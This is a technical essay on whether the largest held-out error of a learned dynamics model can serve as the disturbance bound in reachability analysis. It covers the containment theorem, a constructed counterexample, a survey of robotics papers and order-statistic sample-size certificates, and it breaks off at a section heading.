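# Using the largest held-out error of a learned dynamics model as the disturbance bound in reachability analysis

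## Learned dynamics models, held-out errors and reachable sets

Reachability analysis checks that a machine stays within safe limits by computing every state it can reach. A state is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The reachable set at a given step contains all the states the machine can be in at that step, from a given set of starting states. If none of these sets contains a state that the engineer has marked as unsafe, the machine is safe for all the steps computed. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, compares this with simulation. Each simulation follows one starting state and one sequence of disturbances, and there are uncountably many such combinations, so nobody can simulate them all. A reachability tool instead moves the whole set of states forward one step at a time.

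Computing reachable sets requires equations of motion, and for many robots no good ones are available. Engineers then fit a function to recorded data and use that instead. The function is never exact, so sets computed from it only approximate what the robot can do. To account for this, engineers usually measure the function's errors on recorded data not used for fitting, take the largest error, and enlarge every computed set by that amount.

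People disagree about whether the largest error in a finite recording can be treated as the largest possible error. Some engineers use it as a bound after adding a margin. A statistician can use it to say what fraction of future errors will be smaller. Formal verification requires a bound that holds at every state, which the recorded maximum does not provide. In extreme-value theory, the statistics of largest values, it is data for an estimate. All four approaches start from the same procedure and the same short theorem.

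### The model and its residuals

Write f for the true dynamics: if the machine is in state x and receives input u, its next state is f(x, u). The engineer has no formula for f and can only watch it at work. The learned dynamics model, g, is a function (often a neural network) that predicts the next state from the same x and u. A transition is one recorded step: a state, an input and the state that followed. Its residual is the size of the difference between the true next state and the model's prediction:

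‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖

In one dimension the bars mean the absolute value. In several dimensions they often mean the largest difference in any single coordinate.

Residuals on the training data tend to be too small, because the model was fitted to reduce them. Engineers therefore hold out N transitions, which they use neither to train the model nor to choose it. In its simplest form, the disturbance bound w is the largest of the N residuals on these transitions.

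Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, follow this pattern for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. In their version, the program also learns a neural network model of the machine. They split the recorded transitions into training and validation sets, fit the model to the training set by minimising the mean squared error, and use its validation errors to put upper and lower limits on the error in each state variable.

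Training minimizes the model's average error, even though safety depends on the largest error. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) warn that training on the mean squared error can leave a heavy tail of large errors, which enlarges the reachable sets. They instead train the model to minimize a high quantile of the error.

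Some researchers measure errors along a predicted path instead of one step at a time. In *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability*, Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024) train a network that maps the settings of a manoeuvre, such as the speed at which a car enters a drift, to the whole resulting path. They then record the largest error in each coordinate over each short time interval. The logic is the same as for one-step residuals, which are easier to follow.

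The notation above also treats the machine as deterministic, so the same x and u always lead to the same next state. With random noise, the residual includes the noise as well as the model's error. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that some noise, such as Gaussian noise, has no finite bound. The largest observed residual then cannot bound all residuals, however much data the engineer collects. The deterministic case is more favourable to using the largest residual as a bound, and is the one worth arguing about.

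### Enlarging the reachable sets

Call the reachable set at step k Xₖ, and let U be the set of inputs the machine may receive. A tool that ignored the model's errors would collect the predictions from all states in Xₖ under all inputs in U, and stop there. To account for the errors, the tool adds to each prediction every displacement of size at most w:

Xₖ₊₁ = g(Xₖ, U) ⊕ B(w)

B(w) is the set of those displacements, a ball or a box depending on how one measures size. The sign ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one element from each of two sets. Adding [−w, w] to an interval moves each end outward by w: [a, b] ⊕ [−w, w] = [a − w, b + w]. The sequence X₀, X₁, X₂, … is the tube.

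For example, suppose a one-dimensional model multiplies the state by 0.9 and adds an input of 0.07, and w is 0.02. From the interval [0.5, 0.9], the model predicts [0.52, 0.88], and enlarging this by 0.02 on each side gives [0.5, 0.9] again. A system that starts in this interval therefore never leaves it, provided that the model's errors stay within 0.02.

The enlargements also accumulate, because each one passes through the model at the next step. If the same system starts at exactly 0.7, the tube extends 0.02 to either side of the predicted state after one step, 0.038 after two and 0.0542 after three. This distance approaches 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, ten times the one-step bound. If the model multiplied the state by 1.1 instead of 0.9, the distance would grow without limit.

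This recursion doesn't use probabilities. Maler calls disturbances of this kind set-theoretic, because the analyst specifies which values are possible but not how likely they are. The disturbance may take any value in the set at any step, so it can jump from one extreme to the other and back, and Maler concedes that this can make the analysis too pessimistic. Gupta and Hwang treat the error as chosen by an adversary, who picks the most harmful value at each state. If their tube then intersects the unsafe region, they classify the controller as unsafe for that set of starting states.

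A larger w makes guarantees harder to prove. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) measures this effect on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock between two slopes to climb out of a valley. The paper recomputes the reachable sets for larger and larger errors in the car's control input. Its method can prove that the car always reaches the top as long as the error stays within a quarter of full thrust.

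Exact reachable sets usually can't be computed for nonlinear models, so tools compute somewhat larger sets that contain them. The result is less precise but still valid, because if the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact one. The tools have become fast. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compute 100 steps for a swarm of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables, in about a fifth of a second. They state that their planner's guarantees hold with respect to the learned dynamics, and that bounds on the model's error must be obtained separately. Even a correct set computation therefore guarantees the safety of the real machine only if w bounds the model's error.

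### The containment theorem

The bound w must satisfy ‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ w at every state x in the tube and every input u in U. If it does, every true trajectory that starts in X₀ stays in the tube, meaning that its state at step k lies in Xₖ for every k.

The proof is by induction on k. The starting state lies in X₀ by assumption. Suppose the true state xₖ lies in Xₖ, let uₖ be the input at that step, and let d = f(xₖ, uₖ) − g(xₖ, uₖ) be the model's error there. Since xₖ is in the tube, d has size at most w by hypothesis. The next true state xₖ₊₁ is g(xₖ, uₖ) + d, the prediction from a state in Xₖ plus a displacement of size at most w. By the recursion, Xₖ₊₁ contains every such sum, so it contains xₖ₊₁.

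The theorem applies regardless of how w was obtained, so a correct guess would serve as well as a measurement. It assumes no smoothness, sample size or distribution. The bound w has to hold only at states inside the tube, but a larger w makes the tube larger, so it then has to hold at more states.

The theorem guarantees that the machine avoids the unsafe states if the tube does. A tube that touches those states doesn't show that the machine can reach them, because the part of the tube that overlaps them may contain no true trajectory. For this reason, *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023), which proves the continuous-time version of the theorem, describes its procedure as sound but not complete.

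The hypothesis must hold at every state because the proof uses it once per step, at whatever state the machine occupies, and nobody knows in advance which state that will be. If the error exceeds w at that state, the step from k to k + 1 fails. The proof cannot continue from there, because the true state may now lie outside the tube, where the hypothesis does not bound the error. A bound is sound if it holds at every state and input in its stated domain, and the theorem needs a bound that is sound at least over the tube.

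Some researchers obtain sound bounds. Abate and colleagues start from known but awkward equations and train a neural network as a simpler substitute. Their candidate bound can be the largest error over a finite set of sample points, raised slightly. A solver then exhaustively searches the continuous domain for a state where the error exceeds this bound. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the process repeats. If it finds none, the bound is proved. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) replaces the solver with a faster method that also handles discrete time. It too allows the largest error seen in training as a first guess, which must then be verified. Both methods need the formula for f or, for Mathiesen and colleagues, at least linear functions that enclose it, and an engineer with only recorded data has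 neither.

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) stresses that a recorded transition shows the model's error only at one state and one input. Extending an error bound from the recorded states to every state therefore requires an assumption, which Chung and colleagues state explicitly. They sample manoeuvres at random, take the largest errors, and write "We assume this approach provides an upper bound to the modeling error." The lemma that extends their guarantee to the real robot is conditional on this assumption, and they list the dependence on the number of samples among the method's main limitations. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) want a bound over a whole trusted domain around the data, so they take the largest observed error and add an allowance for how fast the error can change between data points.

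Even dense sampling can miss possible controller actions. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the mountain car's state space into 341,523 cells and needed to know every action the neural network controller could select within each cell. With 100 random samples per cell, they found 344,126 combinations of cell and action. ReluVal, a verification tool that covers every point in a cell, found 344,127. Missing one combination would be excellent for an estimate, but their method requires all of them.

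The alternative to a sound bound is one that holds with some probability. Hashemi and colleagues also compute reachable sets for a learned model and enlarge them by an error measured on separate data. But they conclude only that a real trajectory stays inside with at least a probability that the user chooses, say 95%, so some trajectories may leave. This guarantee also depends on the distribution of states or trajectories, whereas a sound bound does not. A single value of w can make a probabilistic statement true and the theorem's hypothesis false, as a small example can show.

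### A constructed example

The following system is an invention, with numbers that keep the arithmetic short. The state x is a single number in [−1, 1]. The learned model is g(x, u) = 0.9x + u. The true system adds an error r(x) that depends only on the state:

f(x, u) = 0.9x + u + r(x), with r(x) = 0.02(x − 0.7)/1.7 + b(x)

Here b(x) is a narrow triangular bump, like a burr at one spot on a carriage's rail. It rises from zero at x = 0.695 to 0.25 at x = 0.7 and falls back to zero at x = 0.705. Outside the bump, the size of the model's error is largest at x = −1, where it is 0.02, and shrinks steadily towards x = 0.7. An engineer who looked only at the neighbouring states would conclude that the model is most accurate around 0.7.

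The held-out data are N = 200 states drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], each paired with its true next state, without noise. The bump is 0.01 wide and the interval has length 2, so a single draw misses the bump with probability 0.995, and all 200 draws miss it with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the largest residual comes from the sampled state nearest to −1 and is slightly below 0.02. The engineer rounds it up and sets w = 0.02.

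The controller must hold the state at 0.7, and the specification requires x ≤ 0.91. According to the model, the constant input u = 0.07 keeps the state there, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.07 = 0.7. The earlier recursion showed that, for this system with w = 0.02, the interval [0.5, 0.9] maps onto itself. Its upper end is below 0.91, so the engineer declares the controller safe.

If the true system starts at 0.7, the model predicts a next state of 0.7, but the bump adds 0.25 and the state moves to 0.95. The tube from that start is [0.68, 0.72] at that step. One step later the state is about 0.93, still above the limit.

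The recursion was exact, and the data were clean and came from a uniform sweep of the whole state space, but the theorem's hypothesis was false. The theorem requires the residual to be at most 0.02 at every state, and the residual exceeds 0.02 on less than 0.5% of the interval. A state drawn uniformly at random satisfies the bound with probability above 99.5%, but the controller steers the system to the states that violate it.

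In the remaining 63% of cases, at least one held-out state lands on the bump. This almost always pushes the recorded maximum error above 0.021, the largest w for which the specification passes, so the engineer would usually get a warning. Whether the procedure certifies or rejects the unsafe controller therefore depends on which held-out states are drawn.

The smallest sound bound for this system is w = 0.25. With that value, the first set from 0.7 is [0.45, 0.95], which crosses the limit, and the engineer rightly withholds approval. But the same bound would also rule out almost any other use of the machine. For example, if the task is to rest near x = 0 with u = 0, far from the bump, the true system stays within 0.1 of its target, but the tube with w = 0.25 extends beyond [−1, 1] by the fifth step. Mathiesen and colleagues mention that the bound could take different values in different regions,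 which would allow a large bound only near 0.7, but the engineer would have to know where the bump is to use that option.

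## The case for using the largest observed error as the bound

Methods that prove sound bounds need exact equations, and nobody has these for a robot arm with friction, flexible joints and a manufacturer's own motor controllers. A bound proved against a textbook model of the arm would hold for that model, but the model is itself an approximation, so someone would still have to measure how far the real arm departs from it.

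The engineer could instead derive a bound from a limit on how fast the error changes, as Knuth and colleagues do. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, warn that uncertainty estimates based on such limits "can be prohibitively large". For example, Razani (2026), in *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems*, learns the equations of a simulated system with four state variables and two inputs. A lemma in the paper bounds the error everywhere by the largest error on the 1,500 training samples plus an allowance for the gaps between them. The allowance is at least the widest gap times the sum of the Lipschitz constants (limits on how fast a function can change with distance) of the true and learned equations. Each input ranges from −1,100 to 1,100, so wherever the 1,500 samples are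 placed, some point in the square of possible inputs is at least 32 from the nearest one. The two constants add up to at least 548 on the region in question. The lemma's bound therefore exceeds 17,000, while the controller uses a bound of 0.0018, calibrated on measured errors.

Finding the largest recorded error takes one model evaluation per transition, and the resulting tubes are narrow enough for an engineer to use. In the constructed example, their half-width settles at 0.2, compared with 2.5 under the sound bound. The bound is also easy to check while the machine runs. After each step, the controller can compute the residual from the state, the input and the next state, and compare it with w. A single residual above w shows that the bound is wrong, and the engineer can then stop the machine or raise w and repeat the analysis.

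A defender of the practice can argue that a measured number with a margin, monitored in use, is better informed than the alternatives, which for most machines are a made-up number or no verification at all. This argument doesn't require the largest observed error to be a proven bound. I think it is a good argument for measuring, but how well it supports a particular w depends on how the engineer derived w from the recordings.

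### From recorded errors to a disturbance set

The simplest disturbance set is a ball around zero whose radius is the largest residual. A ball gives every coordinate the same limit, even if one is an angle and another a speed, so many engineers use a box with a separate limit for each coordinate.

The box can be centred on a value other than zero. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) centres its disturbance sets on the smallest box that contains all the one-step residuals. The paper identifies an interval from −0.036 to −0.0034 for the change in rotor lift when a quadrotor flies near the ground, so the errors are all negative. An interval symmetric about zero would have to run from −0.036 to 0.036. It would be more than twice as wide, and its positive half would cover errors that never occurred.

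The recording must use the controller's time step. Over short intervals, a model's error grows roughly in proportion to the interval, so a bound measured over 400 milliseconds doesn't apply to a controller that acts every 40 milliseconds. Razani avoids this problem by comparing rates of change instead of next states, but this requires exact derivatives, which the simulation provides but a real sensor would not.

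Holding data out can change the maximum a lot. Razani's largest error is 0.000097 on the training record and 0.00067 on a record made with the controller running, about seven times as much. Zhong, del Rio-Chanona and Petsagkourakis (2025) don't hold data out in *Data-Driven Koopman MPC Using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes*. They fit a Koopman model, which is linear in a longer list of variables computed from the state, and then draw their box around the model's errors on the same data set.

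Outliers are harder because a single transition determines the maximum. One sensor glitch can double w, so it is tempting to delete it. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, describe an earlier study of real robot arms in which researchers looked for model parameters consistent with every measurement under an assumed error bound. Often no such parameters existed, so the researchers had to raise the bounds by hand, and they excluded measurements far from the rest.

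In the constructed example, on average one of the 200 held-out states lands on the bump. When exactly one does, the engineer sees 199 residuals below 0.02 and one of, say, 0.15, which looks just like a sensor fault. Deleting that residual as an outlier brings back w = 0.02 and the false certificate. An engineer should delete a large residual only after finding out what went wrong with the measurement.

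Ordinary sensor noise usually raises the largest observed error. If the sensor is off by at most η, noise in the recorded next state can add up to η to a residual. Noise in the recorded current state passes through the model and can add up to Lη more, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. In the constructed example L is 0.9, so a sensor error of 0.01 could turn a residual of 0.02 into 0.039. An engineer who knows η can subtract the noise's contribution. Leaving it in makes the tube wider than necessary, which is safer than making it too narrow.

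The size of the margin still has to be chosen, and it varies a good deal in practice. Razani multiplies the largest held-out error by 2.7, and a well-documented hardware study used a factor of about 1.67.

### The robot arm

In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020) designed a controller to make the hand of a KUKA arm follow a moving target without hitting obstacles or the arm itself. The controller uses model predictive control. Every 400 milliseconds, it plans a short sequence of moves and carries out only the first. It surrounds each planned path with a tube and accepts the plan only if the whole tube avoids the obstacles.

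The arm has built-in controllers that turn a commanded joint acceleration into motor torques, and their model assumes that each joint accelerates as commanded. The state consists of four joint angles and four joint velocities. The model isn't learned, and nobody fitted it to the recordings, so there is no training data to separate from held-out data, and every recorded step is a fair test.

To find the disturbance bound, the team recorded trajectories and compared each observed step with the prediction. The largest difference in any coordinate was 0.06. "As a precaution" they added some tolerance and designed the controller for 0.1. Their tube after k steps is proportional to

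w(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ)

where ρ, a number below 1, says how strongly the feedback shrinks deviations from one step to the next. The constructed example follows the same formula with ρ = 0.9. Since w is a plain factor in it, going from 0.06 to 0.1 makes the tube two thirds wider at every step.

The mismatch was larger at higher accelerations because the built-in controllers follow fast commands less accurately. Nubert and colleagues point out that a bound of the form c₀ + c₁‖u‖ + c₂‖q̇‖, which grows with the commanded acceleration u and the joint velocity q̇, could make the controller less conservative. They kept the constant bound for simplicity.

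On the real arm, the controller completed thousands of runs with different starting positions and targets, and never came close to hitting an obstacle. Nubert and colleagues attribute this "safe but conservative operation" to the disturbance bound. I think this is good evidence that the arm is safe at that task and at those speeds, but much weaker evidence that 0.1 bounds the mismatch. The tube allows for the worst error at every step, so the mismatch could occasionally exceed 0.1 without bringing the arm close to an obstacle. The paper doesn't report how large the mismatch was during those runs.

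A second experiment in the same paper supports this reading. The team trained a neural network to imitate the planner, which cut computing time by a factor of 200. They divided the disturbance bound into one share for the model's mismatch and another for the network's deviations from the planner. In simulation, the network stayed within its share at only about 90% of the sampled points. On hardware they saw no failures, although the controller sometimes exceeded its input limits, which they attributed mainly to sensor noise and a strong feedback gain. Runs without failures therefore can't confirm a bound, since the robot had none even though the network had exceeded its share in simulation.

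### Reachset-conformant identification

Nubert and colleagues chose the shape of the disturbance set in advance and measured its size. Reachset-conformant identification leaves more of this to an optimiser. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, start from recorded runs of the machine. For each run m and step k, a candidate disturbance set gives a reachable set Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾, and the machine gave a measurement yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾. They then solve

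minimise Σ size(Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾), subject to yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ ∈ Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ for every run and step.

The method searches for the disturbance sets that account for all the recorded data with the smallest reachable sets. The sets are zonotopes, which are shapes built by adding line segments together. A zonotope can be a box, but it can also be slanted. If the model is given and only the disturbance sets are unknown, the problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The method can also adjust unknown model parameters or learn the whole model.

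Unlike a list of one-step residuals, this method works when the sensors measure only some of the state variables, and it can attribute part of the error to the starting state or to the measurements. When the state is fully measured, the errors are additive and each run lasts a single step, it gives the smallest set of the chosen shape that contains the residuals. It therefore generalises the largest-error bound and depends on the data in the same way.

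If all 200 draws in the constructed example again miss the bump, the errors lie between −0.02 and about 0.0035, and the method returns nearly that interval. The tube from 0.7 never rises above 0.735, compared with 0.9 for the symmetric bound, but the true state still jumps to 0.95. Fitting the data more closely therefore makes the false certificate look stronger. The minimisation also removes any slack, so some measurements end up on the edge of the reachable sets, and an engineer who wants a margin has to add it afterwards.

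Lützow and Althoff define "conformant" over all possible test cases, so safety properties carry over from a conformant model to the machine. They add that with finitely many samples, conformance can "not be proven in general", only checked on the samples. Liu and colleagues define it over only the test cases that someone has performed. A model can satisfy this second definition by construction, but that shows only that it conforms to the recordings, not that it will cover the machine's future behaviour. Even so, Liu and colleagues describe their controllers as having "formal guarantees for real systems".

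### Where recent papers get their bound

Papers from 2025 and 2026 obtain the bound in different ways, and those with a stronger basis for it don't always make stronger claims.

Some papers assume the disturbance bound. Shen and Chou choose disturbance sizes of 0.05 for planning and 0.015 for low-level control when a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and 0.3 and 0.1 for a quadrotor. This suits their claim, which concerns only the learned model. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) assumes a convex disturbance set and estimates the tube by simulating the robot under disturbances drawn from that set. According to the paper, the state stays inside this tube "by construction" under every disturbance sequence in the set. Random simulations can't establish that, since they try only some of the sequences.

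Zhong and colleagues use the box around all their measured one-step errors as the bound. They apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, to conclude that a new error falls inside the box with probability at least 1 − ε, at confidence 1 − δ. But the inequality applies to a box chosen before looking at the data, and they chose theirs to contain every data point. Even if the conclusion held, it would allow up to a fraction ε of future errors to fall outside the box. In their main theorem, they claim that the controller's planning problem stays solvable at all times, with a probability that leaves out ε. Their proof treats the box as if it contained every future error, which is the same mistake as in the constructed example.

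Razani gives both a bound derived in a lemma and a measured one. The lemma is sound if its constants are right, but the paper sets the bound it uses by multiplying the largest held-out error by a margin, which replaces the lemma's allowance for gaps. In the simulation, the state stayed inside the tube for all 20,000 controlled steps. The paper calls the bound "certified", which is defensible for this system because the true equations are known and the bound can be checked directly, but would not be if the same method were used on a physical machine.

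In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) set the size of the disturbance set by conformal prediction, which takes a chosen quantile of errors on separate data rather than the maximum. Their robot predicts the future with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a learned internal state. The coordinates of that state have no physical units, so an expert couldn't name a sensible limit for them. Seo and Bajcsy worry less about missing a rare error than about a set so broad that the robot won't act. On a real arm, their safety filter cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%, which is a large improvement but not a guarantee of safety.

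Nearly everyone who computes tubes proves or relies on some version of the containment theorem, but they describe its hypothesis differently. Chung and colleagues state it as an assumption, and Lützow and Althoff concede that data can't prove it. Nubert and colleagues assume in their theorem that the mismatch lies in "some known compact set", while in their abstract they speak of guaranteeing that the arm respects its constraints. I don't think these groups differ much technically, but someone who reads only the abstracts would get very different ideas of how safe the machines are.

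### What a margin can cover

A bound of 0.1 is about 1.67 times the largest observed mismatch of 0.06. Whether that margin is enough depends on why a future error would exceed 0.06.

One reason for a margin is that the recordings missed the hardest moves. The arm's mismatch grows roughly in proportion to the commanded acceleration. If this holds over the whole range, a factor of 1.67 covers accelerations up to 1.67 times the highest one recorded. The joints are limited to 8 radians per second squared, so recordings that reached 4.8 would be sufficient. A margin needs this kind of justification, with a specific cause and range that a few fast test moves could disprove. The margin can also cover small gaps between recorded states if the error changes slowly from one to the next.

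There is no reason to expect the factor to cover errors with a different cause. If the arm brushes against an object or a cable catches, the size of the resulting error is unrelated to 0.06. In the constructed example, the same factor raises w from 0.02 to 0.033. A check over all future steps would now fail, so the engineer would reject the unsafe controller, but only because the limit of 0.91 happens to be close. Any check of up to nine steps from 0.7 would still pass, although the true state breaks the limit on the first step. Covering the bump takes a factor of 12.5, which the engineer couldn't infer from the residuals if all 200 draws missed the bump.

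The margin also doesn't come with a probability. The factor of 1.67 would be the same whether there were 50 transitions or 50,000, even though how many future errors the maximum covers depends heavily on that number. A heavier tool or a worn gearbox would also change the errors.

Razani's simulation allows a rare check of a margin against the true error, because the true coefficients are known. Their differences from the learned coefficients give a largest possible error of 0.0018 over the whole region. This is 2.7 times the largest error on the held-out record, 0.00067, and matches the margin that Razani reports. Multiplying the recorded maximum by the robot arm's factor would have given 0.0011, which is too low. The simulation was noise-free and the model could represent the system almost perfectly, and conditions are unlikely to be as favorable on a physical arm.

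## What fraction of future errors the maximum covers

The largest of N held-out residuals, w, comes with a probability statement about future errors, unlike an engineer's safety margin. If the residuals are i.i.d. (independent draws from the same distribution), the fraction of future residuals below w follows a probability distribution that depends only on N, so the engineer doesn't need to know anything about the model, the machine or the shape of the error distribution. The result describes how often future errors will exceed w, but not by how much.

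### The derivation

Let F(w) be the probability that a new residual is at most w. If w is the largest of N held-out residuals, it covers a fraction C = F(w) of future residuals and misses a fraction V = 1 − C, the violation probability. Both are random, because a different set of N transitions would give a different maximum. We can't compute V for a particular sample because F is unknown, but we can derive the distribution of V over possible samples in a few lines.

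Assume first that F is continuous, so that no two residuals are equal. Choose a level ε, say 5%, and let q be the value that a new residual exceeds with probability exactly ε. Then V is greater than ε exactly when w lies below q. Since w is the largest residual, this requires all N residuals to lie below q. Each does so with probability 1 − ε, and independence allows multiplying these probabilities:

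P(V > ε) = (1 − ε)ᴺ

With ε = 5%, the probability that all 59 residuals miss the worst 5% of errors is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%.

The same argument gives P(C ≤ c) = cᴺ for every c between 0 and 1, which is the Beta(N, 1) distribution. Its mean is N/(N + 1), so the mean of V is 1/(N + 1). The mean of V also follows directly from symmetry. Among the N old residuals and one new one, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability 1/(N + 1).

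Residuals can be equal, for instance when a sensor rounds to whole millimetres. If a new residual equal to w counts as covered, the equation then becomes an inequality, P(V > ε) ≤ (1 − ε)ᴺ, so (1 − ε)ᴺ can only overstate the probability. To see why, let q be the smallest value that covers at least a fraction 1 − ε of residuals. V can exceed ε only if all N residuals are below q, and each is below q with probability at most 1 − ε.

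### Sample sizes

Usually the engineer chooses ε and a confidence 1 − δ, and wants to know how many transitions to hold out. Setting (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

| Level ε | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 270 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |

Raising the confidence 1 − δ takes much less extra data than lowering the level ε. Cutting δ from 5% to one in a million takes less than five times the data, but cutting ε by a factor of 50 takes about 50 times the data. *Prediction error quantification through probabilistic scaling* (Mirasierra, Mammarella and colleagues, 2022) applies the result to the prediction errors of an arbitrary model and recommends a very small δ because it requires little extra data. It uses the simpler and slightly larger N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ). At 95% confidence,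 this gives the rule of thumb that V is at most about 3/N.

The level ε limits how often new residuals exceed w. The confidence is how often the whole procedure, repeated with fresh held-out data, would give a w for which that limit holds. Neither percentage is the probability that the machine is safe.

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying theory of tolerance limits in 1941. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought it into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. Analysts in that field run a reactor simulation with randomly drawn inputs and compare the largest computed value with a technical limit. Their "95/95" rule of 59 runs is the first entry in the table. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* gives 58 because it rounds 58.4 down,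 which leaves the confidence just short of 95%.

### The certificate in the constructed example

With N = 200 and 95% confidence, the formula gives ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. The engineer in the constructed example can state with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of states drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] have a residual above the recorded maximum. Rounding the maximum up to w = 0.02 can only lower that share.

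The residual exceeds 0.02 on a stretch of the bump 0.0092 long, so the true value of V is 0.46%. The statement is therefore correct, and V is about a third of the limit it gives. But the worst error, 0.25, is over twelve times the bound. When all 200 draws miss the bump, the certificate would be the same even if the bump were a hundred times as high.

More data would help only gradually. The engineer would need 598 draws for a 95% chance of hitting the bump at least once. That many draws would hit it three times on average, and with three hits the largest recorded residual would typically be around 0.19, still below 0.25.

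### Using the second or third largest residual

The maximum usually covers a larger fraction of future errors than its certificate guarantees. With 59 residuals, the certified limit on the fraction of future errors above the maximum is 5%, but the average fraction is 1/60, or 1.7%. This extra coverage makes the tube wider, especially if a few errors are very large. Mirasierra and colleagues point out that with Gaussian errors the maximum tends to grow as data accumulate, so a larger held-out set gives a looser bound.

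An engineer with enough data can use the k-th largest residual instead. It lies below q when at most k − 1 of the N residuals lie above q. The number above q has a binomial distribution, hence

P(V > ε) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j residuals out of N. For k = 1 this is the earlier formula. The mean of V is now k/(N + 1).

At 95% confidence and a 5% level, using the second largest residual as the bound requires 93 transitions, the third largest 124 and the seventh largest 234. With the seventh largest, the average V is 3.0%, closer to the permitted 5%, so the bound tends to be lower. It also varies less from one sample to the next. However, *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* notes that the second largest value of a bigger sample can still exceed the largest value of a smaller one.

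Since k must be a whole number, the engineer often can't get exactly the confidence they want. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls this a major limitation of Wilks's method. For example, with 100 residuals and a 5% level, the second largest residual gives 96.3% confidence and the third largest gives only 88.2%. An engineer who wants 95% has to use the second largest and accept a somewhat wider tube.

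Mirasierra and colleagues suggest using the kth largest residual as the bound, with k close to εN/2 and N at least (7.47/ε) ln(1/δ). For ε = 5% and δ = 10⁻⁶, that means 2,065 transitions and the 51st largest residual. They test this on a function of one variable x between −2.5 and 2.5, with Gaussian noise of variance 7x² + 3, and obtain a bound of 10.77. The range that contains exactly 95% of errors is ±3.4 at the centre and ±13.4 at the edges. The certificate still holds because it covers the average over all x, but the bound is about three times too wide at the centre, and more than 11% of errors exceed it at the edges.

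Their remedy is to divide each held-out residual by an estimate of the typical error at that x, and take the k-th largest ratio. Multiplying that ratio by the estimate at any x gives the bound there, so the bound varies with x. The estimate must come from other data, but it needn't be accurate. A poor estimate makes the bound wider, but the certificate still holds because every held-out residual is divided in the same way.

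### A separate limit for each coordinate

When the disturbance bound is a box with a separate limit for each coordinate, each limit has its own certificate, but the containment theorem requires all coordinates to be within their limits at the same time.

Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, compare the probability that each output stays in range with the probability that both do, using 100 simulated pairs of outputs, each with a permitted range from −2 to 2. In their first sample, where the outputs were weakly correlated, each output left its range twice, and four of the pairs had an output out of range. At 95% confidence, each output alone stays in range with probability at least 93.8%, but both stay in range together with probability at least 91.1%. They warn against using the 93.8% figure in a safety analysis.

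For a box centred on zero in d dimensions, at most d transitions determine the limits, one for each, and deleting any other transition leaves the box unchanged. A theorem by Campi and Garatti, restated in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026), therefore bounds P(V > ε) by the same sum as for the d-th largest residual. For ε = 5% at 95% confidence, a box needs 93 transitions in two dimensions, 124 in three, and 234 in seven. If the data also determine where the box is centred, each dimension has two limits, and 2d replaces d.

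A single threshold for all coordinates avoids this problem. Nubert and colleagues used the largest difference in any coordinate, so 59 independent transitions would be enough for the same certificate. Huang and colleagues also use one threshold but get a better-proportioned box. They divide the error in each coordinate by its standard deviation on the training data, then take the largest ratio. When they skipped the division in a test with five coordinates, one with 20 times the noise of the others, the volume of the final reachable set was 554 times as large.

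Shapes with more freedom need more data. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) fits a disturbance set by shifting and shrinking a known shape as a whole, and requires

N ≥ (1.58/ε)(n + ln(1/δ))

where n is the number of state variables. Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC*, let each face of the shape move separately, which adds the number of faces to n. For a square in two dimensions, at the 5% level and 95% confidence, the two formulas ask for 159 and 285 samples. Zhong and colleagues needed a count of this kind for their box, in place of Hoeffding's inequality, and held-out data to apply it to.

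### Coverage on average and coverage for one sample

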